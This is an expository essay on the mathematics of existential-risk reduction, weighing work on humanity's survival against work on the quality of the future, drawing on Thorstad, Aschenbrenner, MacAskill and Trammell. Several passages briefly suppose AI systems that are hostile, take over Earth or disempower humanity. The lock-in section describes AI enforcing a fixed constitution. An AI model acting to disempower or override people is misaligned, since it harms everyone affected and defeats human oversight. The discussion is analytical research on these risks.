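| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Growth raises the value of the action at every level of risk, but by far more under optimistic assumptions than under pessimistic ones. Even with cubic growth, which might come from settling space in all directions at a steady speed, the action is worth only about 60v at a risk of 20%.

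Assuming that we can also make later centuries safer does not help much either. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. Few institutions founded today are likely to last long enough to do either.

A forum reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, points out that a doomed civilisation might still use very advanced technology to create an immense amount of welfare quickly. As an invented example, suppose that every century after this one is worth 1,000v and the risk stays at 20% for ever. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 80v. This wager on sudden abundance does not require the danger to end, but the abundance must come soon, because at that level of risk humanity has only about a one-in-nine chance of surviving ten centuries.

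### If the danger lasts only a few centuries

Thorstad thinks the best way for a pessimist to defend the great value of reducing existential risk is to give up the assumption that the risk is constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation with new and powerful technology might destroy itself or might pass safely through a "time of perils". To model this, suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including the present one, and then falls to a much lower level r_l for good. The future from the end of the dangerous period onwards is worth

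$$V_{SAFE} = \frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

As before, the action adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Someone who survives it will enjoy the rest of the dangerous period for as long as humanity lasts, and has a probability of (1 − r)^(N−1) of reaching the safe period. Putting these together, the action is worth

$$fv\,[1-(1-r)^N] + r(1-r)^{N-1}f\,V_{SAFE}$$

The first term, the value gained during the dangerous centuries, can never exceed v, so any very large gain has to come from the second term. That term is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and the value of the safe future.

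With r at 20%, f at 10%, two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the second term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 9,999v, or about 160v. Thorstad's results for other cases fall off quickly:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should work hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left. Similarly, if humanity faces a 20% risk in each of fifty centuries and survives this one, its chance of surviving the other 49 is about one in 56,000.

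If the dangerous period is short, a high estimate of present risk again strengthens the case for reducing that risk. The product r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r is 1/N. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v if that risk is 20% but only about 20v if it is 2%. With fifty dangerous centuries, the same action is worth 0.1v at 20% and about 7.5v at 2%. Pessimists about present risk therefore have more reason than optimists to care how long the danger will last.

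A later risk of 0.01% is also a demanding assumption. Ord estimates that natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, pose about that much risk over the next century. If that natural risk remained, nearly all human-caused risk would have to disappear permanently for the action to be worth 160v.

### Betting on a safer future

Someone who doubts all this can still wager on it. Suppose they give 5% credence to the case in which the action is worth 160v, and 95% to a case in which it is worth 0.1v. The expected value is 0.05 × 160v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 8.1v, and nearly all of it comes from the case they think is probably false.

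The lowest credence that justifies the wager depends on what else the same resources could do. In an invented example, a project cuts this century's risk by a millionth of its present level, and a century of human life is worth as much as ten billion good lives. The project is then worth 10,000 lives if the danger never ends and 16 million if it ends as in the 160v case. At a 5% credence that it ends, the expected value is about 810,000 lives. If the same money could save 50,000 people from disease, saving them would be better once the credence fell below 0.25%. If it could save only 5,000, the project would be better even if the danger never ends.

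The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point against Thorstad, in a passage that Thorstad (2025) quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, so calling the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", as Thorstad had done, does not refute the point. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, since the project in the example is still worth about 170,000 lives at 1%.

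Chappell, in *x-risk agnosticism*, also gives a reason for granting the time-of-perils hypothesis some credence. Nobody knows which model of the future is right, so he recommends dividing one's credence among several. Doing so can matter a great deal even without a time of perils. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, discusses the Stern Review on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that rate, 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should therefore put the chance at about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.4%, because that would treat the average rate as certain.

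Thorstad's answer is that his opponents have assigned a probability where they needed to argue for one. Strong claims about the distant future are easy to invent. He offers the "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^(−100). Most such claims must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. The versions of the time of perils that make the future enormously valuable also combine several claims:

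- Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20% this century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- It will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, which means to a ten-thousandth of its present level or less.
- It will then stay low for something like a million or a billion years.

If we give the first claim a probability of 50%, and the others 20%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, all four together have a probability of 0.2%, just below the example's threshold of one in 400. But these numbers could easily be too low. A change big enough to make the world thousands of times safer might well last, and raising the last figure from 10% to 50% brings the total to 1%. The first claim also matters less than the others, since the action was still worth about 20v when present risk was only 2%.

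Whether the risk stays low matters much more. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries, but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred. The future after the dangerous period is then worth about 480v instead of 9,999v, and the action is worth less than 8v instead of 160v. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk like this one.

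Chappell replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works and had chosen 1% as an illustration. He also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. That seems right, because most people want to avoid dying in a catastrophe and so have a lasting reason to look for ways to make the world safer, while nobody has a comparable reason to bring about the time of carols.

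The reply from small credences therefore shows that we can't reject the bet just because the danger will probably not end. To decide whether the credence should be 5%, 1% or one in a million, we still need reasons to expect the risk to fall. Thorstad adds that each appeal to a small probability reduces the wager's advantage. For example, a 1% credence that the danger will end, combined with a 1% credence in the moral theory on which this matters so much, divides the expected gain by 10,000. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, finds that the expected-value case for longtermism looks robust, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs.

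### Wisdom and cooperation

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still very young and may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity would become so much wiser, or how this would make existential risk thousands of times smaller.

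He tests the idea on two of the virtues. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for all of humanity, it would represent twenty times as many people, so existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. For India or China, each with more than 15% of the world's population, the factor would be below seven. Citizens' assemblies or commissioners who speak for future generations might make a government more patient. These have helped with climate policy, but voters might reject a government that was far more patient than they are.

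The argument about unity is weaker than it looks, because a twentyfold increase in concern could reduce the risk by a factor larger or smaller than twenty. For example, two rival powers may race to build a weapon that neither would want if it had no rival. Under a common government the race could stop, even if nobody cared more about survival than before. Thorstad is more justified in asking for the details. If the risk fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, the action would be worth only 1.6v, even with just two dangerous centuries.

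### Wealth and the demand for safety

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner argues that existential risk may first rise with economic growth and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one in pollution.

In the model, workers produce either consumption goods, C, or safety, H. Existential risk at time t is

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, C_t^{\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

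so it rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people become richer, each additional purchase adds less to their welfare, while their lives become more worth protecting. They should therefore move more workers and research into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as a "pivot to safety" and notes a surprising consequence. Faster growth can raise the risk in each year and still lower the total risk, because society gets through the dangerous years sooner.

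Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main objections. The first is that most pessimists worry about engineered diseases and hostile AI systems, which come from advances in technology and not mainly from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send them towards it. The second is that the model assumes society will spend the best possible amount on safety, but countries may leave the expense to one another because each bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe.

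Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer the first objection with a new model, and say that they believe it is robust to Thorstad's criticism. Technology, A, now raises the risk directly. A planner chooses what fraction x of possible consumption to allow, so that actual consumption is Ax, and the risk is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where β is greater than both α and 1. This makes it possible to become richer and safer at once. For example, take α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose that technology improves sixteenfold while the planner cuts x to an eighth. Consumption doubles, because 16 × 1/8 = 2. The risk falls to a quarter, because 16 × 1/64 = 1/4. The planner has given up seven-eighths of what people could have consumed, but they still have twice as much as before. If additional consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer,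 a planner will want to make sacrifices like this even without caring much about the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. If the risk were 20% this century and halved in every century after that, humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it stayed at even 0.01% per century, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Anyone who hopes for an endless future therefore has to hope that the risk keeps falling, but that hope is not evidence that it will.

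The second objection still holds in a weaker form. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that technological growth can raise total risk if policy is bad enough. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from declining, and they model a risk that keeps rising with consumption. Timing is another problem. Thorstad points out that risk on Aschenbrenner's original curve may keep rising for several centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the action in the table is worth about 27v instead of 160v.

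If some risky technology already exists, stopping all progress would leave humanity exposed to it for ever. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Someone who accepts this and bets that the dangerous period will end might try not only to prevent a catastrophe this century but also to speed up growth in general, or safety technologies in particular.

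### Settling other planets

A civilisation spread over many planets would be hard to destroy with one asteroid or supervolcano. But Ord puts natural risk at only one in 10,000 for the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Removing all natural risk would therefore barely change a pessimist's estimate of total risk. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect much against the larger dangers, since an AI system that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars too, and so could people determined to spread a deadly disease.

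Settlements around distant stars would be safer, because a disaster would take years to reach them even at the speed of light. Chappell suggests that humanity could eventually spread so far that no catastrophe could reach all of it. Thorstad thinks this will take many millennia. If he is right, humanity has little chance of getting there at a risk of 20% per century, since its chance of surviving even twenty centuries would be about 1%.

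Chappell argues that Thorstad is far too confident about what technology will be able to do in that time. But a small chance of reaching the stars early doesn't help much unless the settlements also spread out quickly, because the first colony would not end the danger. Someone who wagers on space settlement to end the dangerous period is betting that dispersal will be both early and wide.

### Advanced AI and dangers faced once

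*High risk, low reward* barely discusses the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period. In a note, Thorstad explains that the question raises too many conceptual and empirical issues for one paper. This leaves a large gap in the case against the wager, since many pessimists think AI accounts for much of the present risk, and some of them also think AI is what is most likely to end the dangerous period.

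The researcher Carl Shulman gave several reasons in 2022 for thinking that existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. According to EA Forum's *Time of perils*, they include cheap detection and sterilisation that would stop engineered diseases, local production that could recover quickly from disruption, and AI systems that share human aims and could block hostile ones. Shulman also thinks advanced technology could make policies extremely stable. For example, the same AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Such stability would do more than growing wisdom and wealth to meet the requirement that the risk stay low.

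Rendall adds that some dangers come with a transition and do not recur every century. The arrival of AI systems far more capable than people might kill everyone, but if humanity survives it, much of that danger may be over. Nuclear war, by contrast, remains possible as long as countries keep the weapons. In Thorstad's formula, a single dangerous transition this century corresponds to N = 1. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 200v.

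This works only if few dangerous transitions are still to come. If each century brings a new technology with a 20% chance of destroying humanity, the risk never falls, as in Ord's simple model, even though each transition is short. Much therefore depends on whether the first very capable AI systems would make later technologies safer. Rendall thinks a single friendly system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might do so. He considers a 5 or 10% credence that something will secure humanity's long-term survival reasonable, though he calls this a subjective judgement.

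A credence in that range would be more than enough for the wager in the earlier example, provided it applied to a danger that ends soon. Such a credence seems easier to defend for AI than for wisdom or space settlement, because there is at least a definite way AI could reduce many risks together and keep them low. But bad rulers could use the same means of control. Chappell's version involves universal surveillance by an AI "benevolent dictator", and he adds that people would need broad liberal protections against abuse. Without them, humanity might survive for a very long time under a government that made each century worth much less than v.

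## Working on survival or on the quality of the future

People who want to improve the long-run future can try to make civilisation more likely to survive the coming decades, or try to make the future better if it does survive, since a surviving civilisation may still be badly governed. The choice depends largely on how good they expect a surviving civilisation to be. "Good" here means good by the values a person would hold after careful reflection, and a favourable future achieves a large share of what is possible by those values.

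### A model with two factors

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, compares the two kinds of work. On its scale of value, extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution, meaning that person sees only a one in 10,000 chance of anything better.

Let S (for Surviving) be the probability that humanity gets through this century. Let q be the probability that it then lasts for a very long time, such as a billion years, and let F (for Flourishing) be the expected value of the future if it does both. Longtermists think almost all the value at stake lies in the distant future, so a civilisation that dies out in a few centuries adds almost nothing to the total. That leaves

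$$EV \approx S \times q \times F$$

MacAskill and Trammell assume that present actions do not change q. Since q then multiplies the value of every action by the same number, it cannot affect which action is best, so they drop it and compare actions by S × F.

This avoids most of the dispute about whether the dangerous period will end. If later centuries are very risky, q is small, but a small q reduces the value of survival work and quality work in the same proportion.

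In this model, humanity can fail to survive without going extinct. A future in which AI systems disempower humanity probably has some value above or below zero, but most people who work on existential risk would still consider it a catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell therefore count humanity as failing to survive if something happens this century that practically guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They also assume that F is positive, since otherwise survival would not be worth promoting.

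### Comparing the gains

A small increase in S, written ΔS, adds F × ΔS to the value of the future. A small increase in F, written ΔF, adds S × ΔF. If the two increases are equal, work on quality adds S/F times as much value as work on survival.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. The shortfall in survival is 1 − S and the shortfall in quality is 1 − F. Cutting each by a fraction c gains c(1 − S)F in the first case and c(1 − F)S in the second, so the ratio is

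$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

If S = 0.95 and F = 0.05, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to S × F, while one more point of quality adds 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or 19 times as much. Cutting the survival shortfall by 1% raises S by 0.0005 and adds 0.000025 to S × F. Cutting the quality shortfall by 1% raises F by 0.0095 and adds 0.009025, or 361 times as much. The second ratio is larger because the quality shortfall is 19 times the size of the survival shortfall, so a 1% cut in it is a larger change.

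| S | F | Ratio for equal percentage points | Gain from 1% cut in 1 − S | Gain from 1% cut in 1 − F | Ratio for equal proportional cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

(For the last row, MacAskill and Trammell print the gains from closing each shortfall completely. Those are a hundred times larger, but the ratio is the same.)

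In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says the second row is close to his own view. On those numbers, removing all existential risk this century would gain 2% of the value of a best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

Both ratios equal 1 when S and F are equal. A pessimist about quality, who thinks the survivors will waste most of their opportunities, has a reason to work on quality, because securing survival adds little value and quality has much room to improve. An optimist about quality has a reason to work on survival. If S is 80% and F is 90%, work on quality gains 0.89 times as much as work on survival per percentage point, and 0.44 times as much for the same proportional cut in the shortfall from 100%.

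Some people are optimists of this kind because they think one problem decides both survival and the quality of the future. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's summary of the argument, thought that solving AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would probably lead to near-optimal flourishing, and that otherwise everyone would die. On that view, there is little separate work to do on quality.

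A future can be happy and still have a low F. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that a world much happier than ours might achieve only a hundred-thousandth of what is feasible, and that all the joy in it would still be real. The low figure depends on the claim that the best futures are enormously better than such a world. Someone who doubts that claim should use a higher F, which makes the ratios smaller.

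The same arithmetic applies to side effects. With S at 0.95 and F at 0.05, a project that raised survival by one percentage point would do net harm if it also lowered F by more than about a twentieth of a point. Anyone who accepts these numbers should therefore ask what sort of society every plan to prevent a catastrophe would leave behind.

### Neglectedness and tractability

The ratios compare the sizes of two problems, but a large problem may be a poor choice if many people already work on it or if nobody can solve it. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that the quality problem is roughly 100 times as large as the survival problem. They guess that it is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, counting both money and skilled labour.

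One argument for working on the quality of the future is that work on survival will attract more help as the dangers become obvious, because people do not want to die. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe killing them all by 0.1 percentage points. Few people care as much about whether distant star systems are put to their best use. Parts of a popular cause can also be neglected. For example, many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on preventing military coups carried out with AI.

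However, MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. If people already want to survive, showing them the danger may be enough, whereas work on quality may require persuading them to care about something new. Some will resist, for example if they profit from AI systems that ought to have rights. A single foundation can pay for protective equipment or alignment research, but governments need to agree on rules for settling space or for the treatment of digital minds. Many of these questions will also arise only after AI has become very capable, when early work may be irrelevant and AI systems may be able to do the work better. A new field may also take years to produce anything useful, and the important decisions may have been made by then.

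They say that if the case for working on quality fails, it probably fails on tractability. They are most encouraged by the history of work on AI takeover and engineered diseases. Both fields looked nearly hopeless at first but became tractable after years of research and the founding of new organisations. Work on quality could begin in the same way, with small versions of the later problems, such as who may mine asteroids or what values present AI systems should have.

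The two guesses roughly cancel, as MacAskill and Trammell say. If they cancel exactly, the hundredfold advantage in scale remains, and work on quality should be about 100 times as important at the margin. Combining the ends of the ranges in the least and most favourable ways gives a figure between 10 and 1,000 times. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in importance. That caution seems wise, since a hundredfold error in the tractability estimate would remove the advantage, and nobody has yet measured the effect of work on quality.

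In *jackva's Quick takes*, the forum user jackva doubts that the distinction matters much in practice, because few projects predictably help with one factor and not the other. Preventing a coup, for example, might improve both. The model can still rank such projects without anyone choosing between the two factors, since the gain is approximately F × ΔS + S × ΔF.

### If the quality of the future is already settled

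Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, gives another reason to doubt that quality is tractable. It begins with a campaigner who gives a bill a 50% chance of passing a city council. The campaigner could have this credence in either of two cases. If the members are undecided, lobbying could easily make the difference. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already decided but has not said which way, lobbying is probably useless.

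The chance of a great future may be like the second case. Moorhouse and Attubato treat flourishing as a yes-or-no outcome, a future with at least half the best feasible value, and suppose that it has some objective chance p given what the world is already like. They assume that a unit of effort always shifts the log odds of success, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same amount α. The resulting increase in p is αp(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0 and 100%. For someone who is unsure of p and whose average estimate is p̄, the expected increase is

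$$\alpha\,[\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)]$$

where Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how widely the estimates are spread. Suppose a person thinks the chance of flourishing is 10%. If they are sure that p is exactly 10%, the bracket is 0.09. If they instead give a 10% credence to p being 91% and a 90% credence to its being 1%, the average is still 10% but the bracket falls to 0.0171. Their effort now achieves less than a fifth as much.

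Moorhouse's own estimates are less extreme, and this correction reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. He thinks the correction for survival is smaller because we have more evidence about it, including nuclear near misses. Together, the corrections roughly double the estimated value of work on survival relative to work on flourishing.

That is a modest change. If effort moves the log odds of both factors equally, the gains are αS(1 − S)F from survival and αF(1 − F)S from quality, so the ratio of the quality gain to the survival gain is (1 − F)/(1 − S). With S at 95% and F at 5%, the ratio is 19, and halving it leaves nearly 10. The assumption of equal influence over the log odds matters much more than the correction, and the doubts about tractability call that assumption into question.

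Moorhouse and Attubato also conclude from the model that people working on one factor should act as if they were optimistic about the other, which amounts to a wager on favourable futures. Suppose F is either 0.4 or 0.05, with equal credence. Project A raises survival by one percentage point, but only if F is 0.4. Project B raises it by two points, but only if F is 0.05. A's expected gain is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.002, and B's is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A is four times as valuable, even though it is expected to prevent half as many catastrophes.

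### When survival is unlikely

By the same rule, people who work on quality should plan for worlds in which survival is likely. Someone who thinks survival is unlikely in every world has less reason to work on quality. MacAskill concedes in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that his argument does not hold for people who think catastrophe is very probable. If S is 5% and F is 50%, raising S by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as raising F by one percentage point.

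Even a pessimist about survival may gain more by working on quality. If S is 5% and F is 0.1%, a point of quality gains 50 times as much as a point of survival. But low odds of survival also make quality harder to improve. Work on quality matters only if humanity survives, and if survival is unlikely, it would probably happen in strange circumstances, such as after a war destroyed the data centres or a coup put one group in charge of all AI research. What we know about present institutions may be a poor guide to such a world, and the event that saved humanity may also have undone the earlier work.

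These worlds may also differ so much that the same project helps some and harms others. Suppose a 5% chance of survival consists of a 3% chance that governments cooperate unusually well and a 2% chance that a war ends dangerous research. A project to strengthen an international agency might raise F by ten percentage points in the first case. In the second, the victor might use the agency to control everyone else, which would lower F by ten points. The expected gain is 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001, compared with 0.005 if the project had helped in both cases.

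Survival can also be evidence about what people are like. Suppose we think humanity is equally likely to be good or bad at cooperating, and that it has a 9% chance of surviving if it is good and a 1% chance if it is bad. If humanity survives, the probability that it is good at cooperating rises from 50% to 90%. Plans for improving the future should therefore be designed for this more capable civilisation, which may need less help.

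This objection is weaker if survival depends on something narrow, such as whether one faulty component fails. The surviving worlds would then be rare but otherwise ordinary, and existing knowledge would still apply to them. Some work, such as research into which beings can suffer, could also be useful in many different surviving worlds. For a pessimist about survival, the argument for working on quality depends on finding work of that kind.

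### Whether improvements last

Many longtermists conclude that any improvement other than preventing extinction will eventually "wash out", because extinction is permanent while laws and moral customs have always changed. If an improvement lasts for only a thousandth of the future and has no effect afterwards, the figure of 361 in the table falls to about 0.36, and working on survival becomes the better choice.

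MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) replies that some changes this century could last about as long as civilisation does. A change matters in the way extinction does only if it might easily not have happened, persists for a meaningful fraction of the future, and predictably makes the future better or worse. MacAskill thinks several technologies could cause such changes.

In his main example, a dominant power gives an advanced AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, along with control over the police and the army. The power stores copies of the original system in several places. As the working versions learn and change, officials can reload the original to check whether those versions have kept to their task, whereas a human court cannot consult its founders in this way. Rulers who no longer aged, or who could choose the preferences of the next generation,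 could also preserve their values. Eventually, there may also be no major inventions left to make and no rival powers outside the system to bring about change.

Lock-in might begin with power that is secure only for a short time. A government that can stay in office for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The important decisions could therefore come long before anyone can make a constitution permanent.

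Settling space could have a similar effect. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, the first division of territory may last indefinitely. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a discussion of the paper, objected that distant settlements could not stay in contact often enough to keep a common culture. This is a good objection to the idea that a single culture would last everywhere, but it is less of a problem for MacAskill's argument, because each settlement could carry its own copy of the enforcing system, and the settlements could drift apart within limits the first settlers had set.

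MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through mechanisms other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a judgement, and each of these mechanisms requires someone with both the ability and the desire to lock in the future. Even if he is right, altruists may be unable to influence the result. A permanent constitution might be beyond their influence from the start, or might depend on a struggle in which they have no part.

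But the objection also counts against much existing work on survival. If AI systems destroyed humanity, they would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Someone who thinks we cannot predict which civilisations will be better has no long-term reason to prevent this. Extinction from other causes might not leave the universe empty either. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived, and puts the chance that aliens would settle our region at around 50%. If each chance is one half, the two are independent, and any replacement would be as good as humanity, then preventing extinction is worth only a quarter of what it first seemed.

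### Existential risk as the only priority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, "Maxipok", for people who want to do the most good impartially: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against it by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. If b marks the values without the action and x the values with it, the change is

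$$(S_x - S_b)F_b + S_x(F_x - F_b)$$

The first term is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from a better future without one. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction caused by terrorists from 1% to zero, but would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control. The first term is then 0.01F and the second is −0.05F, for a net loss of 0.04F. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing this government. Given the 5% loss, it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

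Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to a single high value, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim "Dichotomy" and consider three arguments for it.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually approach the best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. A second argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations will nearly reach. Even if so, suffering probably has no such limit, so futures could still vary greatly in how bad they are. The last argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it have much value. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups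 may control different parts of space. If a tenth of the resources went to the best use and the rest to things of almost no value, the future would have about a tenth of its possible value. Raising that share to an eighth would do a great deal of good without preventing any catastrophe.

### If the future may be bad

The comparisons so far assume that F is positive. If F is −0.05 and S is 0.95, another percentage point of survival makes the future worse by 0.0005, while another point of quality still improves it by 0.0095. Worlds that come close to catastrophe may also be worse than average, which would make a negative F more plausible for the worlds that survival work saves.

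A commenter on MacAskill's summary concluded that improving the quality of the future is more robustly good than promoting survival, because future societies may create huge numbers of digital minds that suffer. MacAskill agreed with the main point but added that any particular project to improve quality might easily backfire. For example, giving digital minds rights could protect them from abuse, but it could also leave humans with almost no power if digital minds greatly outnumbered humans.

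The sign of F depends partly on how much weight suffering should have relative to happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that bad things should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as good things of the same size. Suppose that nine in ten surviving futures contain happiness worth 0.1 and that one in ten contains an equal amount of suffering. With a weight of 4, F is 0.09 − 0.04, or 0.05. With a weight of 10, it is 0.09 − 0.10, or −0.01, so the sign changes within MacAskill's range. However, he expects large-scale suffering to be less common than missed opportunities for happiness, and suspects that work on those missed opportunities is generally more important.

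Results can be much more extreme if goodness has a low upper limit and badness has no limit. MacAskill and Assadi consider a view on which a happy civilisation in one solar system is already nearly as good as anything could be. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so filling them all with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the probability of this were above one in 10²², the expected value of survival would be negative.

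None of this justifies letting people die. The model leaves out everyone alive today, and MacAskill stresses that people have obligations to them and should not pursue the best long-run outcome by any means. Uncertainty about whether the future will be good or bad can still affect the choice of what to work on, even for someone who thinks it will probably be good. If they give a 55% credence to F being 0.1 and 45% to its being −0.1, the expected value of F is only 0.01. With S at 0.95, raising F by one point is then worth 95 times as much as raising S by one point, provided they can find a project that raises F in both cases.

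## What the need for a rescue says about the world rescued

Preventing a catastrophe changes the long-run future only if humanity would not have survived otherwise. The value of a rescue therefore depends on how good the future would be in the worlds that need one, which may be better or worse than the average world. "Good" here means good by the values of the person deciding whether to attempt the rescue.

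Philip Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, illustrates this with two hypotheses about human psychology. On the first, violence will keep declining until people live in permanent peace. On the second, some anger and impulsiveness will always remain, and will lead to mass torture and world wars however good conditions become. Trammell considers someone who expects a very good future on the first hypothesis and a very bad one on the second. A war that ends civilisation is more likely if the second hypothesis is true, so preventing one mostly saves worlds that this person expects to go very badly. For this person, the risk of war is therefore a safeguard against a very bad future.

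An asteroid, by contrast, is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one. Suppose someone gives 60% credence to the world being peaceful, with a future worth 100, and 40% to it being violent, with a future worth −100. The expected value of the future is 20, so removing a 1% risk from asteroids gains 0.2. If the risk of a final war is 1% in the peaceful world and 10% in the violent one, removing it adds an expected gain of 0.6 from the peaceful world and an expected loss of 4 from the violent one, for a net loss of 3.4. The same person could then support asteroid defence and oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. If both futures were worth saving, the argument would affect only how much effort each risk deserves.

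Food stores for the survivors of a nuclear war are an extreme case, because they save humanity only after most of the world is in ruins. Trammell's point also applies to a project that stops the war before any bomb falls. Even if nobody finds out that the project prevented the war, the world it saved was probably more prone to nuclear war than we had thought.

### The well-run and the badly-run world

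In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the argument with numbers. They use F for the expected value of the future if humanity survives, and assume that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Well-run world | Badly-run world |
|---|---|---|
| Credence beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| F | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
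| Credence if the world needed a rescue | 5% | 95% |

The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%. The last row comes from Bayes' rule. A catastrophe in a badly-run world has a probability of 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, and a catastrophe in either world has a probability of 0.20, so the chance that a world in need of rescue is badly run is 0.19/0.20, or 95%. The expected F of the rescued world is then

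$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 19\% = 1.9\%$$

A rescue is therefore worth about a fifth of what the average F suggests.

We can check this without assuming anyone learns that a rescue was necessary. A project that cuts the risk by a twentieth in both worlds removes 0.1 percentage points in the well-run world and 1.9 points in the badly-run one, or one point on average. Its gain is 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.019 × 0.01 = 0.00019. Multiplying that average reduction of one percentage point by the average F would give 0.001 instead.

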